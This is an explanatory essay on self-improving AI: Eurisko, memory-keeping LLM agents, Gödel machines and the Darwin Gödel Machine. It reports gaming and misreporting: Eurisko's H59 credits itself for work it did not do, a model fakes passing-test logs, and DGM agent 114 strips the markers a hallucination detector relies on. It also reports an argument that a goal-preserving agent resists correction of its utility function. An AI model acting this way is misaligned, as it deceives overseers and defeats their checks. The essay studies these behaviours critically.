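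Another failure, which needed no fix, occurred during what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment. Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Because this heuristic was itself machine-made, it was also marked for deletion, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. If Eurisko had started with the others, it could have lost much of what it had learned.

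### The dispute over AM

Other researchers had trouble working out what Lenat's programs had achieved. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the techniques of his earlier program, also named AM, "somewhat obscure". They used it to illustrate a complaint about their whole field, that researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on.

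The next paper in the same journal issue was *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and the researcher John Seely Brown. Lenat and Brown wrote that the reasons for AM's success had become clear only during the work on Eurisko. They gave much of the credit to representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. AM edited short definitions written in LISP, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the definition of one mathematical idea often gave another. For example, when AM replaced "set" with "list" in its definition of a set of sets, it got a list of lists. Heuristics written in LISP have no such advantage, which is why the first attempts to edit them failed. Lenat admitted that this explanation made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

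That is a candid explanation of why AM worked, but it does less to address Ritchie and Hanna's complaint that outsiders could not see how it worked.

Human judgement also shaped what counted as a discovery. Ken Haase of MIT, who partly rebuilt both programs, describes AM's step from set theory to arithmetic in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM produced a function that replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so any two lists of the same length became identical. A list of three Ts can then stand for the number 3. But Lenat made the connection to numbers himself when he named this class of lists "Numbers". The heuristic behind the step worked only once, because it could do nothing further with the kind of concept it had produced.

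Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder, noting that most AI projects got no further attention after a few examples, whereas Lenat had gone back to explain what went wrong. Both have a point. Lenat's explanation is plausible and detailed, but he based it on the same runs it explains, and he said himself that only work in new subjects could test it.

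### Retellings and the recovered code

According to a popular story, the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered again. The story comes from Lenat, who told Johnson that they had said this after his second win. His 1983 paper does not mention a threat. He revised it in October 1982, three months after that win, and it refers to the upcoming 1983 contest. The threat may have come later, or the story may have become exaggerated. An Alignment Forum entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg repeats it as fact.

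The same entry compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and describes one that listed itself as the source of other heuristics. In Lenat's paper, H59 listed itself as the source of conjectures, and in Johnson's article, it did so for new concepts. In all three accounts, a rule entered its own name as the source of work it had not done.

For about 40 years hardly anyone could check these accounts against the program, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for the file names that Lenat's thesis gives for AM. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search led to Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive, which had kept them behind a password during his lifetime. The files included AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a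 copy that runs on a revived version of Lenat's programming system.

Eurisko was a real, working program, and anyone can now read its heuristics in full. The code has not yet shown how the winning fleets came about. Lenat ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may hold a different version of the program, and a new run would not include the choices he made each morning.

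## Language-model agents that keep notes on their own work

Lenat sorted Eurisko's new rules by hand each morning. Many language-model agents now do some of this sorting themselves by writing notes after a task about what worked or failed. If the model's weights are frozen, everything the agent learns is in its stored notes, which a person can in principle read.

### How a note changes what the agent does

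A frozen model responds only to the text it receives, so an earlier task can affect a later one only by changing that text. In symbols:

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, and M(x) is the set of notes that the scaffold selects from memory for it. The square brackets mean that the scaffold joins the two into one text. The frozen model is π, and y is its output, such as the next click on a web page. By the hundredth task, M has changed 99 times. The model has not changed, so without memory the agent would approach that task exactly as it approached its first.

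*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a website. Without memory, the agent reads a table headed "Recent Orders" and gives the date of the latest purchase. With memory, it goes to the full order history and gives the right date. The story below ends with this example, but its earlier task is invented to show where a note in the agent's memory could come from.

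Suppose a customer asks what their cheapest order ever cost. The agent opens the account page, finds the lowest figure under "Recent Orders" and reports it.

The agent then gets feedback on its attempt. Nobody gives it the right answer, so the scaffold prompts the same model to judge whether the attempt succeeded, based on the request, the record of the agent's actions, the final page and the reply. The model responds that the agent looked only at recent orders and classifies the attempt as a "failure".

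The scaffold then asks the model to distil a lesson from the failure. Its instructions allow at most three notes per attempt and forbid any mention of the particular website or request, so that the notes will apply elsewhere. One note might read:

- Title: Look beyond summary tables
- Description: A table of recent items may leave out older ones.
- Content: If a question covers a whole history, open the full list and check that it goes back to the first entry before answering.

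The scaffold adds the note to a file with the request and the record of the attempt. It also saves an embedding of the request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

Some time later, another customer asks for the date of their first purchase. To retrieve notes, the scaffold computes an embedding q of the new request and compares it with each stored embedding e:

similarity = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

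The result is close to 1 for requests with similar meanings and lower for unrelated ones. The question about the cheapest order might score 0.8, and a request to put shoes in the basket might score 0.4. ReasoningBank takes only the notes from the closest match. Because it compares requests and ignores the content of the notes, the agent can miss a useful lesson that it learned on a very different task.

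Finally, the scaffold puts the note into the model's standing instructions and asks the model to discuss at each step whether the note is relevant. The agent then opens the full history and finds the earliest order.

If the model had wrongly accepted the first answer at the feedback step, the scaffold would have saved "read the Recent Orders table" as a method that works. The note would have stayed in memory, because ReasoningBank never deletes notes.

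### Agent Workflow Memory

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later agents. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent wrote a critique of its failed attempt and reread it before trying the same task again. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft and saved working code as skills it could reuse and combine.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) brought reusable skills to web browsing. The agent stores workflows, which are routines for common parts of a task. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, each recording what the page shows, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}" and the workflow works for any product.

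The agent can write workflows before the test or during it. If people have supplied worked examples, it extracts workflows from them in advance, and its memory then stays the same during the test. Otherwise it starts with no workflows and works through the tasks in order. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent extracts workflows and adds them to memory only if it did.

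Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first saved a workflow for finding a place by name. When a task asked for a place's zip code, the agent followed that workflow, added some steps and saved the result as a longer one. Most of the improvement on the map tasks came within about the first 40 tasks.

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Using GPT-4, the agent with memory completed 35.5% of them. The best earlier agent without human guidance specific to the sites completed 23.5%, and it received more detailed versions of the pages. When Wang, Mao and colleagues gave that earlier agent the same simplified pages as their own agent, it completed only 15.0%, so memory may have added about 20 points. The agent with memory also did slightly better than a system with 14 workflows written by human experts, which completed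 33.0%.

Some of that gain came from tasks that nearly repeated earlier ones. Many WebArena tasks use the same template with different details, so a workflow from one can nearly solve the next. With only one task per template, the agent scored 33.2% with memory and 20.5% without it. This gap is smaller but still large, and the agent had fewer tasks to learn from.

On Mind2Web, which tests agents on a much wider range of websites, workflows from supplied examples raised the share of correct steps from 36.2% to 45.1%. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 2.0% to 4.8%. The agent chose the right part of the page more often, but its score for choosing what to do there fell slightly. Wang, Mao and colleagues suspect that the workflows sometimes led it to choose actions that did not suit the page.

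Agent Workflow Memory describes a problem with turning whole workflows into single commands. A flight-booking command typed "New York" into a form, and the site showed a list of nearby airports. The command could not choose one because it ran through its fixed steps without looking at the page.

### ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank stores general advice instead of steps, and it learns from failures as well as successes. It started with an empty memory when Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 684 WebArena tasks. They also retested Agent Workflow Memory, and both systems retrieved notes the same way. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

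| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank has an agent write notes on what it learned from past successes and failures, then use them in later tasks. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the notes raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with notes did better on these tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did without them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the gains were 4.6 points for Flash and 3.4 for Pro.

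Agent Workflow Memory did much worse in the retest than in its own paper, and it slightly lowered Claude's score. The newer models may already have been able to carry out the routines that GPT-4 had to learn. The shared retrieval method may also have been a poor fit for workflows, since the original agent kept a collection of workflows for each website, while this version received notes from only the closest earlier task. The retest does not separate these explanations, but it shows that a memory system's gain on one model may not carry over to another.

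On the shopping tasks with Flash, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7%. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a routine copied from a failed attempt tends to fail again.

The agent scored 39.0% on the shopping tasks with no memory, 49.7% with notes from the one most similar task, and 44.4% with notes from four tasks. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra notes conflict or distract the agent. Using notes from only one task also lets the stored file grow without making the model's input longer. *Auto-Dreamer*, a 2026 paper on tidying agents' memory offline, says that ReasoningBank's fast-growing store adds a substantial amount of text, but Ouyang and colleagues measured only about 4% more text per task than with no memory. The agent read and wrote extra text to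 judge its work and extract lessons, but it finished tasks in fewer steps.

Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% and found similar success rates across that range. The actual judge, which seems the weakest part of the design, was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Part of the reason its errors didn't matter more may be that the agent can ignore a note that doesn't fit. But these tests counted only completed tasks, and later experiments with stored experience found that an agent can complete more tasks while its notes make it less careful about harm.

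### PILOT, which corrects a run in progress

These agents write their notes after a task has ended, so the notes can't help with that attempt. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into a worker and a supervisor so that it can also learn during a run. The worker does the task while the supervisor, which runs on the same frozen model, monitors it. The worker can report progress, or ask a question and wait for a reply. The supervisor can send guidance that the worker reads on its next turn, stop the worker, or save a skill during the run for later workers to load.

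Separating the supervisor from the worker addresses a common problem in long tasks, where the worker's input fills up with commands and error messages that make it harder to notice that the whole approach is failing. One task involved Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The worker spent more than 20 minutes adjusting a program that kept drawing its matches. The supervisor then told it to "change strategy completely" and start from a published program. The worker found one in a public archive, adapted it and met every target.

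Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Starting each task with a fresh memory, PILOT passed 71.9% with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi K2.6. The best of four other scaffolds reached 66.9% with each model. The researchers then read PILOT's successful runs and counted those in which the supervisor found a real problem and the worker succeeded by following its advice. These made up 10.6% of successes with Kimi and 2.3% with GLM. The GLM share amounts to less than two points of the pass rate, so the corrections they counted explain only part of PILOT's five-point lead with that model.

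To test learning over time, Xiao and colleagues ran the same 89 tasks repeatedly, starting each round with the skills saved from earlier ones. GLM's best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9%, a gain of 13 tasks, and Kimi's rose from 68.5% to 80.9%. By the later rounds, both models were writing over 40% less text per task.

These gains reflect practice more than general skill, because the agent repeated the same tasks and was instructed to save one skill per task, named after that task, with the exact commands it had used. The gains also compare the starting score with the best score from the later rounds, which can be higher through luck alone. After each round, only notes from runs that passed the benchmark's own tests were kept, and an agent handling someone's email has no such test to filter its notes.

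Luck and repetition don't explain all of PILOT's gain, though. Two other scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi, started with the same skills and instructions and also repeated the tasks, but their best scores with GLM rose by only 7.9 and 2.3 points. PILOT apparently makes better use of practice, which would help a team that gives an agent similar work every week.

### Dreaming and dots

Companies began selling agents with this kind of memory in 2026. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of a feature called dreaming for developers who run agents on its platform. Dreaming runs on a schedule, reviews past sessions and stored memories for patterns, and reorganises the memory. Because it covers many sessions and agents, it can find a mistake that each agent makes only occasionally, or a preference that a team shares. ReasoningBank would miss such patterns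 because it learns from one task at a time and only adds notes.

In its summary of a conference session, Anthropic (2026) says that dreaming also "verifies" memory. Verification could catch false lessons that a mistaken judge lets through, if the process has something reliable to check the notes against. Anthropic does not explain in the summary or the announcement what the process checks them against.

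Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. Review lets them reject a bad lesson before any agent uses it, but someone has to read every change and recognise the bad ones. The announcement does not mention a way to delete an individual memory or roll back an update.

The announcement's only performance figure for dreaming comes from a customer, the legal AI company Harvey, whose completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. Its agents had remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic does not give the starting rate or the number of tasks, but a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so the agents must have been failing at least about five tasks in six. A few notes about file formats could produce such a rise if the same obstacle had been blocking most of the work. An agent that already completed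 half its tasks could at most double its rate.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents for ordinary users as well as businesses. According to the Japanese version of the launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and connects to more than 4,000 apps. It learns continuously from feedback, and the longer someone works with it, the more it picks up their preferences, their way of thinking and the standard of work they expect. Stored notes would be enough to produce this effect.

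Users' controls over a dot include permissions and approvals. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) lists built-in safeguards, control over what a dot can access, and review of its actions. In an example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-matching policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), John Voorhees, a journalist who tried a dot for several days, reports that it started with access only to its own computer and asked for more as tasks required it. He could view a list of its recent activity but could not search their conversation.

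Approving an action doesn't mean approving the lesson the dot draws from it. A user who allows one refund request can see exactly what the dot is about to send. But if the dot also concludes that this user likes to pursue every small refund, that conclusion will affect many later actions, possibly without the user's agreement. To correct it, the user would need to be able to see and delete the lesson itself.

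Most public evidence about how well dots learn comes from hands-on use. Voorhees used his more and more, but a few days of use can't show whether the dot improved or he got better at using it.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should go much further and learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Models have learned a great deal from human text, but developers have used up much of the best of it, and it cannot contain discoveries that people have not yet made. An agent's own experience keeps growing, and as the agent improves, it can learn from harder tasks. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated around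 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Today people often rate a model's answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. Silver and Sutton say such ratings limit the system to ideas the raters already recognise as good. They want rewards based on consequences, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate. People can still supply these rewards, for example by saying how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe. Silver and Sutton also propose that agents learn over months or years instead of starting afresh in each conversation.

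Today's note-keeping agents only partly fit this picture. They learn from their own work, but ReasoningBank's feedback is a model's rating of a transcript, which is close to the kind of rating that Silver and Sutton want to replace. PILOT's final check is closer to what they want, because the benchmark tests whether the work succeeded. In both systems, most of the underlying model's knowledge still comes from human text, and PILOT's worker succeeded at Core War by finding a program that a person had written. The measured gains show that experience is a useful addition to human data, but not that it can be the main source of learning.

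Silver and Sutton accept that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which learn less from people may be harder to understand. But they see safety benefits too. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when its surroundings change, and could notice that its behaviour is worrying people and stop. People could correct a badly chosen reward step by step. If a system's goal was to make paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the world's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which would slow self-improvement.

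However, the agent can influence the signals that are supposed to correct it. If it gets a higher reward when people seem satisfied, it can earn that reward by fixing the problem or by hiding it, and the update rule reinforces whichever works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this kind of objection in a 2025 reply to the essay, arguing that it left the problem of what to reward unsolved. The correction can also fail without deception, as with the customer-service agent whose unrequested refunds pleased its customers.

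Step-by-step correction works best when the harm is visible, people notice it early, and they can still change the system. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that it guarantees nothing. The need for physical experiments delays a new drug, which still has to be tested on patients, but it does much less to slow an agent that works entirely on a computer, such as the web agent that made most of its progress on a map site within about 40 tasks.

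## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code

Agents that keep notes change the text their model reads, but not the code that engineers wrote around the model. An agent that can rewrite this code can change far more, including how it makes later changes. A bad edit can then spoil every later edit, so the agent needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. A very strict rule is to keep an edit only after proving that it helps.

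### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program around this rule and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose best-known work concerns formulas that refer to themselves. One part of the program acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the program itself. Its programmers supply axioms, the statements a proof may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever people know about its surroundings, and the utility that it should maximise:

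u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value.

The proof searcher tries rewrites, each paired with a proof about it. When it finds a valid proof that making a rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace anything, even the proof searcher.

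"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so a proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. The machine therefore never makes a small improvement that blocks a larger one it could have expected to find. This is why Schmidhuber can say that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they would help. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this because, he argued, people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt changes because they did well in a test.

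In practice, a lack of axioms stops the machine long before Gödel's theorem does. For example, whether a coding agent would do better with a tool that runs tests depends on how a model with billions of weights reacts to the tool's output, and on which bugs people will ask the agent to fix. Nobody has axioms that settle either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example, and points out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

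### When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

A program that can rewrite any part of itself might also rewrite its goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would avoid changing its goal, because a future version with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future.

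Their example is a chess agent that types its moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. To see what different agents would do, suppose good play earns 0.5 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and each move counts for 90% as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5.

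| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whose moves it predicts | Value of playing on | Value after the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present self's | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present self's | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present one | its changed self's | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because every later move will then score 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't consider that changing itself will alter its moves, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't type the command because it predicts that it would have no reason to play well after the change, which is a loss by its present standard.

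Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will keep acting optimally according to its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, that it knows what each modification would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility depends on whether it has modified itself.

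No language-model agent comes close to meeting the theorem's assumptions about optimal policies and known consequences, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the systems below. It also implies that if designers get the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected.

Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their result covers changes to the utility function but not changes to its inputs. A realistic chess agent would not replace its goal, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

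### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Python code that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files and edits them, but only by overwriting the whole file. The system then repeats a cycle in which an existing agent, the parent, produces a changed copy of itself, the child.

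It picks the parent at random from an archive of earlier agents, with the odds set by a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solved only 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1, or 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless its score is already perfect.

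A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. Following a fixed prompt, o1 writes a feature request for one improvement meant to help with any code. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The prompt also shows o1 the benchmark's private tests, so the answers could in principle leak into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

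Each child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that ReasoningBank's developers also used, the strongest agents attempt 200 tasks in total. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main SWE-bench run, the system discarded nearly half of the new agents because they did not meet this requirement.

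In the notation of the update loop, θ is the agent's code. Part of the update rule f is inside θ, because the parent's code determines how well the parent carries out the edit. The choice of parent, the request from o1 and the tests are outside θ, so the agent cannot change them. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code also gets better at changing its own.

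### Results after 80 iterations

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. In a separate run using Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

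A simple agent running on a better model can now outscore the agent produced by 80 rounds of editing. A successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, started from a simple agent running on GPT-5 mini that solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before it had made any changes to itself.

The comparisons within the experiment have stayed more relevant. Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and reran it. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

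| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system improved its coding but not its ability to edit itself. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. By this comparison, a little over a third of the full system's gain came from better agents making better edits, and the rest came from trying many edits and testing them.

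The archive mattered more. Without it, one poor edit became the starting point for all later ones, and the score hardly changed. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always edited the best agent would not have built on either one.

The SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run of each version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The full system was fairly consistent on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. It cost about twice as much to run on SWE-bench as either of the two main comparison versions.

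### The tools it invented

The edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent were practical ones:

- It can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
- It can replace one passage of text in a file. The edit fails if the passage is missing or appears more than once, which prevents changes in the wrong place.
- It rejects its own answer and tries again if the answer is empty or changes only test files.
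- It summarises the earlier part of a conversation when the text gets too long for the model.
- It writes up to three solutions, runs tests on each and keeps the best, with a model to break ties.
- It shows its earlier solutions and their test results to the model before the next attempt.

An experienced engineer could have suggested any of these. The text-replacement tool, which appeared in agent 24, was the most productive, and many later agents descend from that agent. Other agents in the archive had tried the same feature with different code and got quite different scores. Testing identified the version that worked, which would have been very hard to do by proof.

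To check whether the improvements depended on one model, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the starting agent and the best agent. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred much less well, raising the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gains of little more than one point are weak support.

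Agents improved on one benchmark also did better on the other. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, while the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. A tool for careful edits to large files probably helps with small exercises too, but a tool developed for small exercises is less likely to help with large files.

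### The hallucination experiment

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed, though none had been run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a fake log then becomes part of the model's input, so the model later treats its code as tested.

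Zhang and colleagues tried to stop this by running the system for 150 iterations with a new objective. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. A task earned one point if the log contained no faked tool use, and a second if the model also used tools every time the agent called it. An agent's score was its average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code put special markers around the record of the call. A model that imitates such records tends to copy the markers too, so the detector counted a fake whenever they appeared in text the model had written itself.

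Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors had first improved how the code logged tool use, which made fake tool calls easier to spot. Later versions tried several remedies, including deleting a reported tool call from the model's text if no call had taken place. The model may still produce fake calls, but it no longer reads them back as fact. Zhang and colleagues found no reward hacking in this agent.

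Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The new code instead stored each tool call as a structured record, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The model could still invent test results, but it no longer had markers to copy into them, so the detector found nothing.

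Out of context, the edit looks like routine tidying. It's hard to tell whether the agent made it to evade the detector. The score would have been the same either way, because the system rewards any change that stops the detector from flagging a problem, even by accident.

Agent 114 altered the evidence that its scoring code read, but not the code itself or its objective. The footnote by Everitt and colleagues does not rule out this kind of reward hacking. Eurisko's H59 had done something similar when it added its own name to the list of discoverers.

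The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found that reward hacking was more frequent when agents could see it, though they give no figures. An agent that can read the detector's code can see which text it looks for and keep that text out of the log with a small edit. If the code is hidden, the agent has to find such an edit by chance or infer it from the logs and instructions. Hiding the code made this less likely, but the markers were still in code that the agent could edit. A safer design would have recorded tool calls outside the agent's reach, for example in the program that runs the tools.

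Researchers found the edit through the archive, which stores each agent's parent and the exact lines of code that changed. This record also makes rollback possible. Agent 114 was only two changes away from the starting agent, so anyone checking its perfect score had little to read and could easily see that the markers were missing. Sakana AI says the record helped the researchers catch the problem quickly, but that more work is needed to prevent such cheating.

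Someone reading a record like this still has to know what to look for. The researchers had written the markers themselves, so they would recognise their removal at once. They would have found it harder to spot the problem in an agent that scored 1.8 after forty edits, one of which slightly weakened the detector.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine that agents good at coding are also good at improving themselves, and found that it held only weakly. Some high-scoring agents produced poor descendants, while some lower-scoring agents started lineages that kept improving.

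They propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. What they would like to know is the score that the best member of the clade will have reached when the search ends. Since that lies in the future, they estimate it from the tests run so far:

estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes six of 10 tasks, and its two children pass three of 10 each. Agent B passes four, but its children pass six and seven. A's clade has passed 12 of 30 tasks, or 40%, and B's has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A nearly three times as likely as B to become a parent.

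The system chooses a clade by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each clade from the range consistent with its test results and picks the highest. Clades with few results have a wide range, so the system sometimes picks them over clades with higher estimates. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a child that fails its first few tasks instead of running it through a full batch.

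In completed searches, the researchers compared each method's estimates with the best score that an agent's descendants reached. When agents that had been through more tests were given more weight, the correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.78 for the clade estimate. Without that weighting, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.51, so the clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is less certain than it appears from the weighted figures. On Polyglot, its advantage was large with or without the weighting.

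Both systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, it raised its GPT-5 mini agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. This agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people.

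The paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, includes a theorem that connects the method to his original Gödel machine. A system that knew the true value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every modification uses the same amount of it. This setting is much easier than that of the original machine, which had a single life and had to use some of its resources on proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates the clade values, and it does not prove that any particular edit helps.

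### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt to o1 suits only coding. Getting better at a task outside coding, such as writing poetry, also doesn't by itself make an agent better at changing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), which shares two authors with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, addresses both problems by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left, and it may edit any part of the code, including its own. The archive works as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

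On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. The researchers also ran the new system for 100 iterations on two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The figures are median test scores from five runs, and higher is better.

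| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the rise came from learning to use the right one. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, but hyperagents reached their scores without the adaptation, which people had to do separately for each kind of task.

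In the robot task, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The hand-adapted system often produced rewards that taught the robot to stand tall. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that taught it to jump, which gets the body higher.

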